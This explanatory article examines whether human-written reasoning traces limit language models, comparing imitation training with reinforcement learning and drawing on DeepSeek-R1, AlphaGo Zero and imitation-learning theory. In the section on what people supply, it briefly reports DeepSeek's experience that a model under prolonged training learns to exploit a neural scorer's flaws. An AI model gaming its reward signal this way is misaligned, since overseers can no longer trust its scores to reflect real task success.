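# Human-written chain-of-thought data as a limit on reasoning models

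## The claim that human reasoning examples hold models back

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, or a reasoning trace. Developers can teach a model to produce them by training it to imitate worked solutions, or by giving it problems with checkable answers and rewarding attempts that reach the correct answer. The second method spread quickly in 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called it the "de facto new major stage" of model training in a year-end review excerpted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025).

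That shift brought an argument against the first method, or at least against the version that relies on human-written traces, which people compose as training examples. The best-known form of the argument comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, whose paper on its R1 model appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives four objections to human-written traces: they are slow to scale, they carry human cognitive biases, they cap a model's performance at the level of the examples, and they keep the model from finding better strategies that people do not use.

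### What a reasoning trace looks like

One of the problems in the R1 paper asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. A textbook might solve it like this:

> Let y = √(a + x). Then y² = a + x and x² = a − y. Subtracting gives y² − x² = x + y, so (x + y)(y − x − 1) = 0. Since x ≥ 0 and y > 0, we have y = x + 1. Hence x² + x + 1 − a = 0. The only non-negative root, x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, is the required sum.

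Someone working on scrap paper might write something closer to this:

> Square both sides: a − √(a + x) = x². Isolate the root and square again: x⁴ − 2ax² − x + a² − a = 0. There's no x³ term, so the four roots add up to 0. Is the answer 0? Try a = 3. Then x = 1 works, since √(3 − √4) = 1, and x can't be negative because it equals a square root. So the sum isn't 0, and squaring must have introduced false roots. The quartic is hard to factor in x, but it's only a quadratic in a: a² − (2x² + 1)a + x⁴ − x = 0, with discriminant (2x + 1)². So a = x² + x + 1 or a = x² − x. The second makes a − x² equal to −x, but a − x² is a square root, so x = 0 and a = 0, which is ruled out. The first gives x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. For a = 3 this gives x = 1, which matches the earlier solution.

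Both versions reach the same answer. The textbook version is shorter and easier to follow, but it doesn't show why anyone would think of introducing y. The scrap-paper version includes a wrong answer, the test that exposed it, and the change of viewpoint that led to the right one. An intermediate version of DeepSeek's model started like the scrap-paper version. It squared twice, reached the quartic, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back to the original equation.

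### Imitation, and trial and error

Both training methods usually start from a base model, a network trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions or reason at length. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far.

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, continues this training on chosen examples. Write x for the question and y₁, …, y_T for the tokens of the example response. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss

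$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where π_θ(y_t | x, y_{<t}) is the probability that the model gives to the example's next token after reading the question and the example up to that point. A token that the model already thought fairly likely, with probability 0.5, adds 0.69 to the loss. One to which it gave a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9. So the loss is greatest where the example departs most from what the model would have written. The formula has no term for whether the answer is right, and none for who wrote the example. When another model wrote it, usually a stronger one, researchers call the procedure distillation.

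Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model by checking its answers instead of giving it worked examples to imitate. In a toy problem from the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, the model must find the sum of all primes below 20, and it gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77. It isn't given any steps to follow. The program or model that checks the answer is called the verifier.

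DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero, the model behind the paper's central argument. For each question the current model wrote 16 attempts. A rule compared each final answer with the known one (for programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases), and a second rule rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in the designated place. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then scored each attempt against the others in its group. If the G attempts at a question earn rewards r₁, …, r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

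$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If only the first attempt in a group of four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. (This standard deviation is calculated by dividing by G. Dividing by G − 1 gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5, and the published formula doesn't specify which to use.) Training then makes the first attempt more probable and the other three less probable.

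If every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards equal the mean and the model learns nothing from that question, so the method depends on the model sometimes succeeding on its own. A single success among 16 attempts earns an advantage of about 3.87. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so when a model reaches a dead end, backs out and finishes correctly, training reinforces the steps that led to the dead end along with the rest.

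SFT and RLVR can also be combined. A developer can sample attempts from a model, discard those with wrong answers, and fine-tune the model on the rest. Sasha Rush's bibliography of work related to OpenAI's o1, *awesome-o1* (2024), lists a 2022 method of this kind, STaR, and notes that its inventors justified it as an approximation to reinforcement learning. STaR uses the SFT loss on traces that no human wrote, so supervised training doesn't have to use human-written data, although much of the debate conflates the two. If a model does better with reinforcement learning than with SFT on human solutions, the cause may be the human-written solutions or imitation itself.

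### DeepSeek's argument and its four claims

Guo and colleagues grant that models have gained from learning high-quality multistep traces, but they object that dependence on human-written traces "slows scalability and introduces cognitive biases" (a parallel version of the paper, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has "hinders" for "slows"). They also argue that training models to replicate human thought leaves their performance "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars" and prevents them from exploring "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". Neither sentence comes with a citation or an experiment.

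Guo and colleagues first state the harm to exploration as a fact, but one paragraph later they call it a hypothesis, which is the better word. They explain that DeepSeek skipped SFT before reinforcement learning because of "our hypothesis that human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". R1-Zero's accuracy on a well-known mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in training, which is strong evidence that a model can do without a stage of human traces but much weaker evidence that such a stage would have held the model back. DeepSeek itself did not stop at R1-Zero, whose traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. R1 began with a cold start, a short round of SFT on selected traces before reinforcement learning, for which DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of a "conversational, human-aligned thinking process".

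The claim about scale is an economic one about how many good traces people can write, how fast, and at what price. It could be true even if human traces were the best teaching material.

The claim about bias concerns cognitive bias, a systematic error of judgement such as letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. Guo and colleagues name no particular bias. For the claim to hold, the traces must contain such errors, fine-tuning must pass them on, and the model must not have already learned them in pretraining. Pretraining text contains an enormous amount of human misjudgement.

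If human examples cap a model at "the level of the examples", that level could mean the average contributor, the best contributor, or everything the contributors know between them, and these are very different limits. A model that learned algebra from one person and geometry from another might beat both on a mixed exam without exceeding either in their own subject.

Limiting a model's accuracy is different from preventing it from finding new strategies, although the paper presents one as the result of the other. A model could outscore the people who wrote its examples by using their methods with fewer mistakes, without finding any new strategy. It could also reason in a way no person would and score no higher. The paper refers to strategies that are both "superior" and "non-human-like", so its claim needs evidence of each.

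Researchers often report pass@1, the average accuracy on a single attempt, and pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries. Its pass@1 is 1%, but with 100 independent attempts it has a 63% chance of at least one success. Training that makes it solve the problem regularly will greatly raise pass@1, even if the model has learned no new strategy.

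### Where the argument came from

Earlier versions of all four claims appeared in work on the game of Go. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with random moves and learned by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote that expert data is "often expensive, unreliable, or simply unavailable" and that even reliable data "may impose a ceiling on the performance of systems trained in this manner". They also described strategies beyond traditional Go knowledge. In its public announcement, DeepMind (2017) limited the complaint about human knowledge to "some problems".

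AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and the result has lent authority to the argument ever since. But the human data it did without were records of moves, which showed what experts played and not how they decided. Go's rules also provide a perfect verifier, and the program had no pretraining on human text. Applying the result to language models requires an analogy that holds despite all three differences.

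OpenAI applied the idea in 2024 to o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* credits reinforcement learning with teaching o1 to refine its chain of thought and correct its own mistakes. The Interconnects newsletter post *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* quotes a blunter remark from an unnamed OpenAI speaker, who recalls that what "immediately jumps to mind is to have humans write out their thought process", but says a model that uses reinforcement learning to generate and hone its own chains "can do even better than having humans write chains of thought for it". Interconnects attributes the remark to OpenAI's blog post. *ChatGPT o1*, a launch-time video review, credits a similar disclosure to a video on OpenAI's YouTube channel and adds that the company kept the model-written chains that led to correct answers. The remark reports, without figures, that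 the model's own chains worked better. This is a more modest claim than DeepSeek's because it leaves open whether human chains did any damage.

Karpathy offered a reason in early 2025, in a post about R1 that Lex Fridman read aloud on his podcast (*Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*). He wrote that a model could never learn these problem-solving strategies by imitation, because its cognition differs from that of the person writing its examples, who would not know what to write down. He repeated the point that December in his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, arguing that nobody can say what the best reasoning traces look like for a language model, so it "has to find what works for it". On Karpathy's account, even a person who reasoned without error or bias could produce a poor example for a model to copy, because the reasoning might not suit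 the model.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, made the broadest case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025). They argue that an agent trained to imitate human thought may inherit "fallacious methods of thought deeply embedded within that data". For example, an agent trained on the reasoning of five thousand years ago would have explained a physical problem by spirits, one from a thousand years ago by God, and one from three hundred years ago by Newtonian mechanics. People got past each of these explanations by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton think machines must do the same. They also doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thought, and suggest symbolic or continuous computation as alternatives.

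People who cite their essay often omit two details. The "impenetrable ceiling" they describe comes from human raters, who reward only what they can recognise as good, and they do not apply the phrase to written traces. Their warning about inherited fallacies covers agents that learn only to match human experts' answers, so reinforcement learning against an answer key does not avoid the problem if the key is wrong. This hardly matters in school algebra, but it might matter a great deal in medicine or economics, where R1-Zero's training method would be open to the same objection as the human-written traces it does without.

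Silver has since acted on the strict version of the view. *Learning from Experience* (2026) reports that he left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, describes it in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as scaling reinforcement learning without pretraining or human data.

### Four things that people supply

R1-Zero is nowhere near that strict. People contribute to a reasoning model in at least four ways, and it dispensed with two of them.

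| What people supply | In the case of the equation above | Part of R1-Zero's training? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Textbooks, web pages and forum threads about algebra | Yes, through the base model |
| Questions with answers | The equation and the correct sum | Yes |
| Written traces | The textbook solution, as an example to imitate | No |
| Judgements of individual steps | A tick or a cross beside each line of an attempt | No |

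Judgements of steps have their own row because they involve no imitation. The model writes the attempt and a person marks its steps, usually to train a second model, called a process reward model, to mark steps at scale. A rater may still penalise a good step that looks odd, which is the problem Silver and Sutton describe. DeepSeek had a different reason for leaving process reward models out of R1-Zero's training. In its experience, a model under prolonged training learns to exploit a neural scorer's flaws.

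ARC Prize, the organisation behind a series of reasoning tests, greeted the result with the heading "R1-Zero removes the human bottleneck". That fairly describes the last two rows, but sceptics point to the first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On DeepSeek’s r1*, found the model's supposedly emergent habits unsurprising, since basic problem-solving strategies are all over its original training data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the pretraining data of R1-Zero's base model included chains of thought. R1-Zero therefore did not have to learn from scratch that one can stop, doubt and start again. Reinforcement learning had to make it do so more often and at better moments, and how much more it did is disputed. The narrower practical question is whether adding a stage of imitation on traces that people wrote for training helps or hurts a base model that has already read a vast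 amount of human reasoning.

### Three explanations for a bad lesson

If training on human-written reasoning examples hurts models, or at least helps them less than the alternatives, the cause could be human thinking itself, as DeepSeek claims. Two other explanations don't require any defect in how people think.

Human traces may leave out the search, because people publish the finished solution and discard the failed attempts. *o1-Coder* (2024), an attempt to reproduce o1 for programming, attributes the shortage of training data to people rarely recording their thought processes. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) uses traces deliberately built to include backtracking and reflection instead of going straight to the answer. A model trained only on finished proofs has no example of what to do when an approach fails. If this explanation is right, the remedy is better records of human thinking,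 with the dead ends left in, and imitation itself is not the obstacle. In support, Rush's bibliography cites *Stream of Search* (2024), which found that models trained on written-out searches, including inefficient ones, became better at searching.

The traces may instead be too unlike the model's own text. Researchers call data off-policy when something other than the model in training produced it, and *O1 Replication Journey* applies the label to reasoning steps that people provide. Such data could do harm through the SFT loss. When a mathematician skips a step that seems obvious or uses an unusual turn of phrase, the model gives the next token a tiny probability. The loss is largest at these tokens, so training does the most to raise their probability, whether or not they help solve the problem. This explanation is close to Karpathy's complaint. If it is right, traces from a very different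 model would also teach badly, and rewording a human solution in the model's own style would help even if the reasoning stayed the same.

The third possibility is that the traces contain inferior human habits of thought and the model learns them. Claims about cognitive biases and fallacious methods assume this. If it is true, rewording the traces would not fix the problem, and neither would having people think aloud, since that would record the bad habits more faithfully. A model should then show specific human errors more strongly after training on human traces than before, and should lose some of them when the traces come from elsewhere.

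The three explanations can all be true at once, in different proportions for different tasks, which makes them hard to tell apart. Fine-tuning one copy of a model on human solutions and another on model-written traces, and comparing their scores, doesn't separate the explanations. Model-written traces usually also contain more search and read more like the student model's own text. Higher scores from training on them would therefore fit all three, including the two in which people reason perfectly well.

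## What theory says imitation can and cannot reach

The SFT loss has a lowest possible value, and a short calculation shows what a model that reached it would do. Write p(y | x) for the probability that a demonstrator, the person whose traces the model copies, answers question x with response y. Averaged over the demonstrator's responses, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=H(p)+D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

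The entropy H(p) measures how much the demonstrator's responses vary, and training can't change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is zero when the model gives every response exactly as often as the demonstrator does, and positive otherwise. A perfect imitator therefore makes the same mistakes as the demonstrator, equally often, so if the demonstrator solves 70% of a set of problems, the model does too.

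A model that imitates several demonstrators copies the mixture of them all. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that if all the demonstrators answer the same questions equally often, the model's expected score is the mean of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them. For example, demonstrators who score 60%, 70% and 80% produce a model that scores 70%. This result makes DeepSeek's cap precise and puts it lower than DeepSeek's wording suggests, at the level of the average contributor. But the proof assumes unlimited data and a model that samples from the mixture exactly as learned. Real models don't fully meet these assumptions, so they can score below or above the average.

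### How small errors build up

A real imitator makes some errors of its own, and a trace has many steps in which to make them. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the number of steps. Let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the probability that the imitator departs from the expert at any one step, measured in situations the expert would reach. If each step costs at most 1, the total expected cost J satisfies

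$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon,$$

where π is the imitator and π* the expert. The square appears because a slip can take the imitator somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples to follow, and every later step may then go wrong too. Take 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand. If each slip stayed isolated, the imitator would average 0.1 errors per trace. If the first slip ruined everything after it, the average would be about 4.9. The bound allows up to 10.

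Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. The imitator acts, the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the imitator retrains on the enlarged dataset. If the expert can recover from any single mistake with a small, fixed loss, the imitator's extra loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, rather than its square. For a reasoning model, this would mean asking people to continue its unfinished and partly mistaken attempts. People would still write the resulting traces, but the traces wouldn't resemble textbook solutions.

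For over a decade, many researchers took the squared bound as a reason to distrust plain imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the problem is often smaller than it looks. They analysed the logarithmic loss, the same loss that SFT uses, and proved that for an expert who always makes the same move in the same situation, with probability at least 1 − δ,

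$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

J now stands for reward, R is the largest total reward a trace can earn, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The number of steps no longer appears. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, R is 1 whether the trace has ten steps or ten thousand.

Foster and colleagues' result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's. Ross and Bagnell took the error per step as given and worked out the worst it could lead to, while Foster and colleagues worked out how much error remains after n complete demonstrations. Minimising the logarithmic loss fits the probability of the whole trace, so their bound covers the chance of departing from the expert at any step. The bound could still depend on the trace's length through |Π|, the size of the policy class, but it need not when the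 learner uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do.

In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the imitator's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task. It did grow with length when a model had to close strings of brackets in the right order. They attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex expert.

The result also requires the learner to be able to represent the expert. If every policy it can represent departs from the expert at some minimum rate per step, the shortfall can again grow in proportion to length. Karpathy's complaint that a model's cognition differs from a person's applies here, because a human trace may depend on a diagram, or on a memory of a similar problem, that the model doesn't have. Experts who vary their moves are also harder to copy. In the worst case, the shortfall shrinks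 in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n.

Foster and colleagues construct an example in which an expert's first move follows a very complicated pattern, but the second move can repair any first move. A learner that only studies recordings of the expert needs many examples to copy the first move. One that can act and get corrections needs very few, because it can ignore the first move and learn the repair. A model trained on human traces might similarly waste effort on their wording if that wording is hard to predict and doesn't affect the answer.

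### Averaging out independent errors

To beat its demonstrators, an imitator has to do something other than reproduce the mixture of their behavior. The simplest option is to lower its temperature, a setting that controls how it samples. At temperature 1, a model samples each option in proportion to its learned probability, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable one. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature acts as a majority vote among the demonstrators, and that this vote can outperform the best of them.

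Suppose three people answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A model that has perfectly learned the mixture of their answers performs as follows.

| Demonstrators who are right | Share of questions | Model's accuracy at temperature 1 | Model's accuracy near temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 67% | 100% |
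| 1 | 18.9% | 33% | 0% |
| 0 | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |
| All questions | 100% | 70% | 78.4% |

The model has the same training and parameters in both columns, but lowering the temperature raises its accuracy from 70% to 78.4%, above every person it learned from. Even a single demonstrator is enough if that person's mistakes are random, because the right answer is still the most common one.

A model trained on many people's writing can be much more accurate than any one of them when there are many possible wrong answers. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs by simulated experts about fictional people and places. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of queries correctly at temperature 0, because the experts agreed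 on the true answer more often than on any particular false one. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

If the three people in the table all miss the same 30% of questions, every vote is unanimous and the model stays at 70%. Voting can't remove a bias that all the demonstrators share, and it can worsen one that most of them share. When two of the three people make the same mistake on a question, the model answers it correctly a third of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperatures near 0. Theory therefore supports one part of DeepSeek's claim about bias. If most traces share an error and training passes it on, adding more traces of the same kind won't dilute it.

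The proof also treats each response as a single choice, while a reasoning trace is a long series of choices. Two people who reach the same answer by different routes don't agree on the next word. Zhang and colleagues did find the effect over whole games of chess, where some of their models outplayed everyone in the training data, but the gain on written reasoning could be smaller.

### Selecting the right answer

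Models can also do better than the average demonstrator because people tend to write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On an evenly mixed exam, each scores 60%. If the lawyer writes 80% of the training text on law and the cryptographer writes 80% of the text on cryptography, a model that copies the mixture in each field scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, without needing a low sampling temperature. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, a model can beat both in this way only if being better at a question is positively associated with being likelier to write about it. The advantage disappears when people write most confidently about subjects they misunderstand.

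A verifier can improve on a majority vote because it needs only one correct answer to choose from. At least one of the three independent demonstrators is right on 97.3% of questions, so a program that could recognise the correct answer would raise the score to 97.3%, from 78.4% with a vote. It would also choose correctly when a shared bias led most of the demonstrators to the same wrong answer, but it can't help when every answer is wrong. Methods such as STaR, which train the model on attempts that pass the check, also make it more likely to succeed on the first try. Because the verifier adds information that the demonstrators did not supply, even a model that began by only imitating them can surpass them this way.

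### Combining what no one person knows

Suppose one person knows that a composer was born in Graz, and another knows that Graz lies on the river Mur. Neither can name the river that runs through the composer's birthplace, but a model that learned from both might. Abreu and colleagues built a test like this, where each question requires two facts and no simulated expert knows both. They argue that a model will learn to chain facts if chaining is simpler than memorising the answer to every two-part question. Such a model would answer questions that all the experts it learned from would fail, although each separate fact would still come from one of them.

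Methods are harder to recombine than facts. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide reasoning into skills, such as substituting an expression into an equation, and routing, which determines what information each skill receives. Suppose every trace that solves one equation for x immediately substitutes the result into the second equation. A model can imitate those traces perfectly without learning that the two steps are separable, or that the expression for x could be useful later. Kong and colleagues prove that the traces alone can't show whether the two steps are separable, because they fit both possibilities equally well.

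Reinforcement learning can produce variations and reward those that work. In experiments with made-up string operations, Kong and colleagues got the best results on unfamiliar combinations when supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had covered every basic operation and reinforcement learning then trained the model on combinations missing from the SFT data. On this account, imitation teaches the basic operations but shows them in too few combinations.

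### A maze with no wrong turns in the examples

The most direct theoretical comparison of SFT and RLVR concerns giving up on a failed approach, a skill that finished solutions never show. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, represent reasoning as a search through a maze. A path leads from the start to a fork with W branches. Each branch passes through K "diamonds" and ends in a leaf, and one of the W leaves is the target. A diamond is a pair of nodes with L parallel edges between them, like L interchangeable ways of carrying out a step. The model chooses each move based only on its last one. The target doesn't influence its choices, so the model has to try branches until it finds the right one.

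Pretraining teaches the model only the map. At every node it chooses evenly among the available edges, including the one it has just used. When L is 5 and the model is returning from a wrong leaf, it has six edges to choose from at the far side of a diamond, and five of them lead towards the fork. At the near side it also has six, but only one leads towards the fork and the other five go back across the diamond. It therefore continues towards the fork with probability 5/6 at the far side and 1/6 at the near side.

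Wei and Kim then fine-tune this model on shortest paths from the start to the target. These paths contain no backward moves, so the SFT loss has no terms for them. Fine-tuning raises the probability of continuing forward to 1 but leaves the probabilities of continuing backward at 5/6 and 1/6. In a wrong branch, the resulting model goes straight to the leaf and starts back, but it soon turns round by chance and goes all the way to the leaf again. Each extra diamond multiplies the expected time to escape by roughly (L + 1)²/L, or 7.2 when L is 5.

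In the RLVR version, the same pretrained model makes its own attempts, with a reward for reaching the target and a small penalty for each step. Wandering back and forth in a wrong branch adds up to a large penalty, so training favours moves that get the model out. At middle depths, the probability of continuing backward may fall at first, because the model can't tell a sensible retreat from a pointless U-turn. As its forward moves become reliable, pointless U-turns become rare and the probability rises. Wei and Kim prove that the model ends up always continuing in its current direction, going forward to the leaf and then backward to the fork.

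The expected search time is of order WK after RLVR and of order W·L^K after SFT. With W = 3, K = 3 and L = 5, these expressions equal 9 and 375, but the actual averages are higher because the expressions leave out constants. The exact average after RLVR is 36 steps. After SFT, the model enters two wrong branches on average before it finds the right one, and the recurrence in Wei and Kim's proof gives about 1,580 steps to get out of each, for a total close to 3,200.

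Wei and Kim also prove that this result does not rule out imitation or human examples. They fine-tune the original pretrained model on the RLVR model's traces, including wrong branches and retreats, with the ordinary SFT loss, and search time falls back to order WK. In another experiment, they add training on a random share of the backward moves to the SFT model, and its searches get shorter as the share rises.

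How well the examples teach this model depends on whether they contain dead ends, not on who writes them. The model would learn just as well from a person who wrote down every wrong turn and retreat, and just as badly from an RLVR trace with its wrong turns edited out. For the equation with nested square roots, the shortest path is the textbook solution and the useful trace is the scrap paper. The theorem therefore supports the explanation that human traces leave out the search, but has no bearing on whether people think badly.

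Some of the damage can also be repaired without retraining. If a separate program stops the SFT model from repeating a move it has already made, search time drops from order W·L^K to order WKL, or from 375 to 45 in the example. The bigger reservation is that Wei and Kim's base model has learned the map but has no particular tendency to retreat from a dead end, whereas real base models are pretrained on text in which millions of people change their minds. SFT on polished solutions would therefore start from a model with more of that tendency, and the gap might be far smaller than the theorem suggests.

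### Reinforcement learning needs a first success

The maze also spares reinforcement learning its greatest difficulty. Wei and Kim's attempts have no length limit, so even a model that wanders at random reaches the target eventually, and their training rule averages over every attempt the model could make. Real training uses a few short attempts per question. If a correct attempt has probability 0.001, a group of 16 contains at least one with probability

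$$1-(1-0.001)^{16}\approx 0.016,$$

or about 1.6%. The other 98.4% of groups teach the model nothing about getting the answer right. A developer would need about 63 groups, or 1,000 attempts, per success. At a probability of one in a million, it would take about 62,500 groups.

Probabilities this small arise easily because the chances at each step multiply. A solution that needs ten unusual choices, each of which the model makes one time in ten, has a probability of one in ten billion. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) notes that a learner with sparse rewards may, in the worst case, have to explore every path to find one that earns a reward. Twenty two-way choices in a row give more than a million paths. The standard way to reduce this search is to use expert demonstrations, for instance by starting the learner from situations an expert has reached.

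Kong and colleagues describe the same limit for a single useful move, such as checking an answer by substitution. Let q be the share of attempts that contain the move, Δ the amount by which it raises the chance of success, and s the overall success rate. Among successful attempts, the move's share exceeds q by

$$\frac{q(1-q)\Delta}{s}.$$

Suppose 1% of attempts include the check, and attempts succeed 50% of the time with it and 10% of the time without it. Then the overall success rate, s, is 10.4%, and about 4.8% of successful attempts include the check. Training on successes therefore makes the check nearly five times as common, and further rounds can make it more common still. But if no attempts include the check, q is zero and so is the expression, however valuable the check would be.

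This gives human-written traces a role that is missing from DeepSeek's argument. If a few worked examples raise the chance of a correct attempt from 0.001 to 0.05, the share of groups with at least one success rises from 1.6% to 56%. The same arithmetic can also support DeepSeek's argument. Probabilities add up to 1, so SFT that makes human approaches more likely makes everything else less likely, and a promising non-human strategy could fall from one attempt in a hundred to one in ten thousand. Both effects are possible in theory, and only measurement, often with pass@k, can show which is larger in a given case.

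### When reinforcement learning should help at all

It is not obvious that reinforcement learning should ever beat fitting the data directly. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, study the question for human preference data, which consists of pairs of responses with a record of which one a person preferred. A developer can fit the language model to those choices directly, or train a reward model on them and use it to score new responses from the language model, which is then improved using those scores. The second method adds no information about what people prefer, because the reward model was trained only on the original data. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same language model if the reward model and the language model are equally expressive and training finds the exact optimum.

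In practice, the longer route, which first trains a judge and then uses reinforcement learning to train a writer, does better. When the researchers trained language models to summarise text, it won by a steady 10 to 12 percentage points in head-to-head comparisons. They tested several explanations. One was that extra samples, even redundant ones, make the optimum easier to find, but nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference. The explanation that held up best was that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A limited dataset may be enough to train a good judge even when it isn't enough to train a good writer, and reinforcement learning then only has to look for writers that the judge rates highly.

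If that is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing almost as simple as judging, and the advantage shrank to about one percentage point at most. They also scored summaries by word overlap with a particular human-written reference, and the advantage disappeared. Judging by that score requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it.

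These experiments didn't involve reasoning, but the theory predicts that reinforcement learning should suit mathematics with known answers especially well, because comparing a number with an answer key is far easier than solving an equation, and the key adds information from outside the model. It should help less in tasks where recognising good work takes as much skill as producing it. Swamy and colleagues also predict that reinforcement learning's advantage would vanish with unlimited data, because the examples would show the right response in every case and a judge would add nothing. Some of the apparent limit on imitation may therefore come from a shortage of good examples, which is DeepSeek's complaint about scale.

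## Experiments in Go and chess

Online servers hold millions of human Go and chess games, and anyone can measure a program's strength by having it play. If imitation still falls short in Go and chess, a lack of data is unlikely to be the reason.

### One network, two teachers

AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, but this is weaker evidence against human data than it looks, because the two programs also had different neural networks. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new network designs on identical data, the new one rated roughly 1,200 points higher on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

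A less famous experiment in the same paper is a fairer test. The researchers trained two copies of one network, the first on human games from the KGS server and the second on games the program played against itself. For each position, the network gives every move a probability and forecasts the result. Apart from a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, the loss is

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a,$$

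where v is the forecast, z is the actual result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), p_a is the network's probability for move a, and π_a is the target for that move. In the human-trained copy, π_a is 1 for the move the person played and 0 for all others. (The forecast term had a hundredth of the weight in this copy, to prevent overfitting.)

In the self-play copy, the targets came from a search. Before each move the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and π_a reflected how often the search had tried move a. The search usually found stronger moves than the network proposed on its own. Training moved the network's output towards the search's results, and the improved network made later searches stronger. The program played 4.9 million games in three days.

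The second term of the loss is the SFT loss for a single move, so both copies learned their moves by imitation, one from people and the other from a search-assisted version of itself. The experiment therefore tests the use of human examples more than it tests imitation.

In positions from professional games, the human-trained network picked the professional's move 54.3% of the time and the self-play network 49.0%. But the self-play program beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. The better predictor of human moves was the worse player, which is the clearest experimental support for the ceiling argument. (Silver and colleagues also compared how well the networks forecast the winners of professional games, but their text favours the human-trained network and their table of errors favours the other.)

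However, the KGS games were played by amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the best human play would have imposed the same limit. The self-play network also trained on positions that its own moves led to, while the human-trained network trained only on positions that people had reached. Some of the human-trained network's weakness may have come from unfamiliar positions rather than bad examples.

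### Old openings and new ones

Through self-play, the program arrived at much of conventional Go. After three hours of training it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do, and by 19 hours its games showed a grasp of influence and territory. It found five joseki (standard corner sequences) that are common in professional play. At 47 hours the corner sequence it played most often was the 3-3 invasion, which professionals often use, but it later favoured a previously unknown variation. It understood ladders, a simple kind of capturing sequence, only late in training, although human players learn them almost at once.

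A larger self-play network, trained for 40 days, matched professionals' moves 51.3% of the time, slightly more often than the smaller network. By this measure, the stronger network's play was no less human.

DeepSeek's claim about exploration concerns models that start from human examples, and DeepMind had already built such programs. The version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol first learned to predict expert moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. Despite this start from human examples, in the second game it played move 37, which surprised Lee and the commentators and which people still discuss as an example of superhuman knowledge. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play that move.

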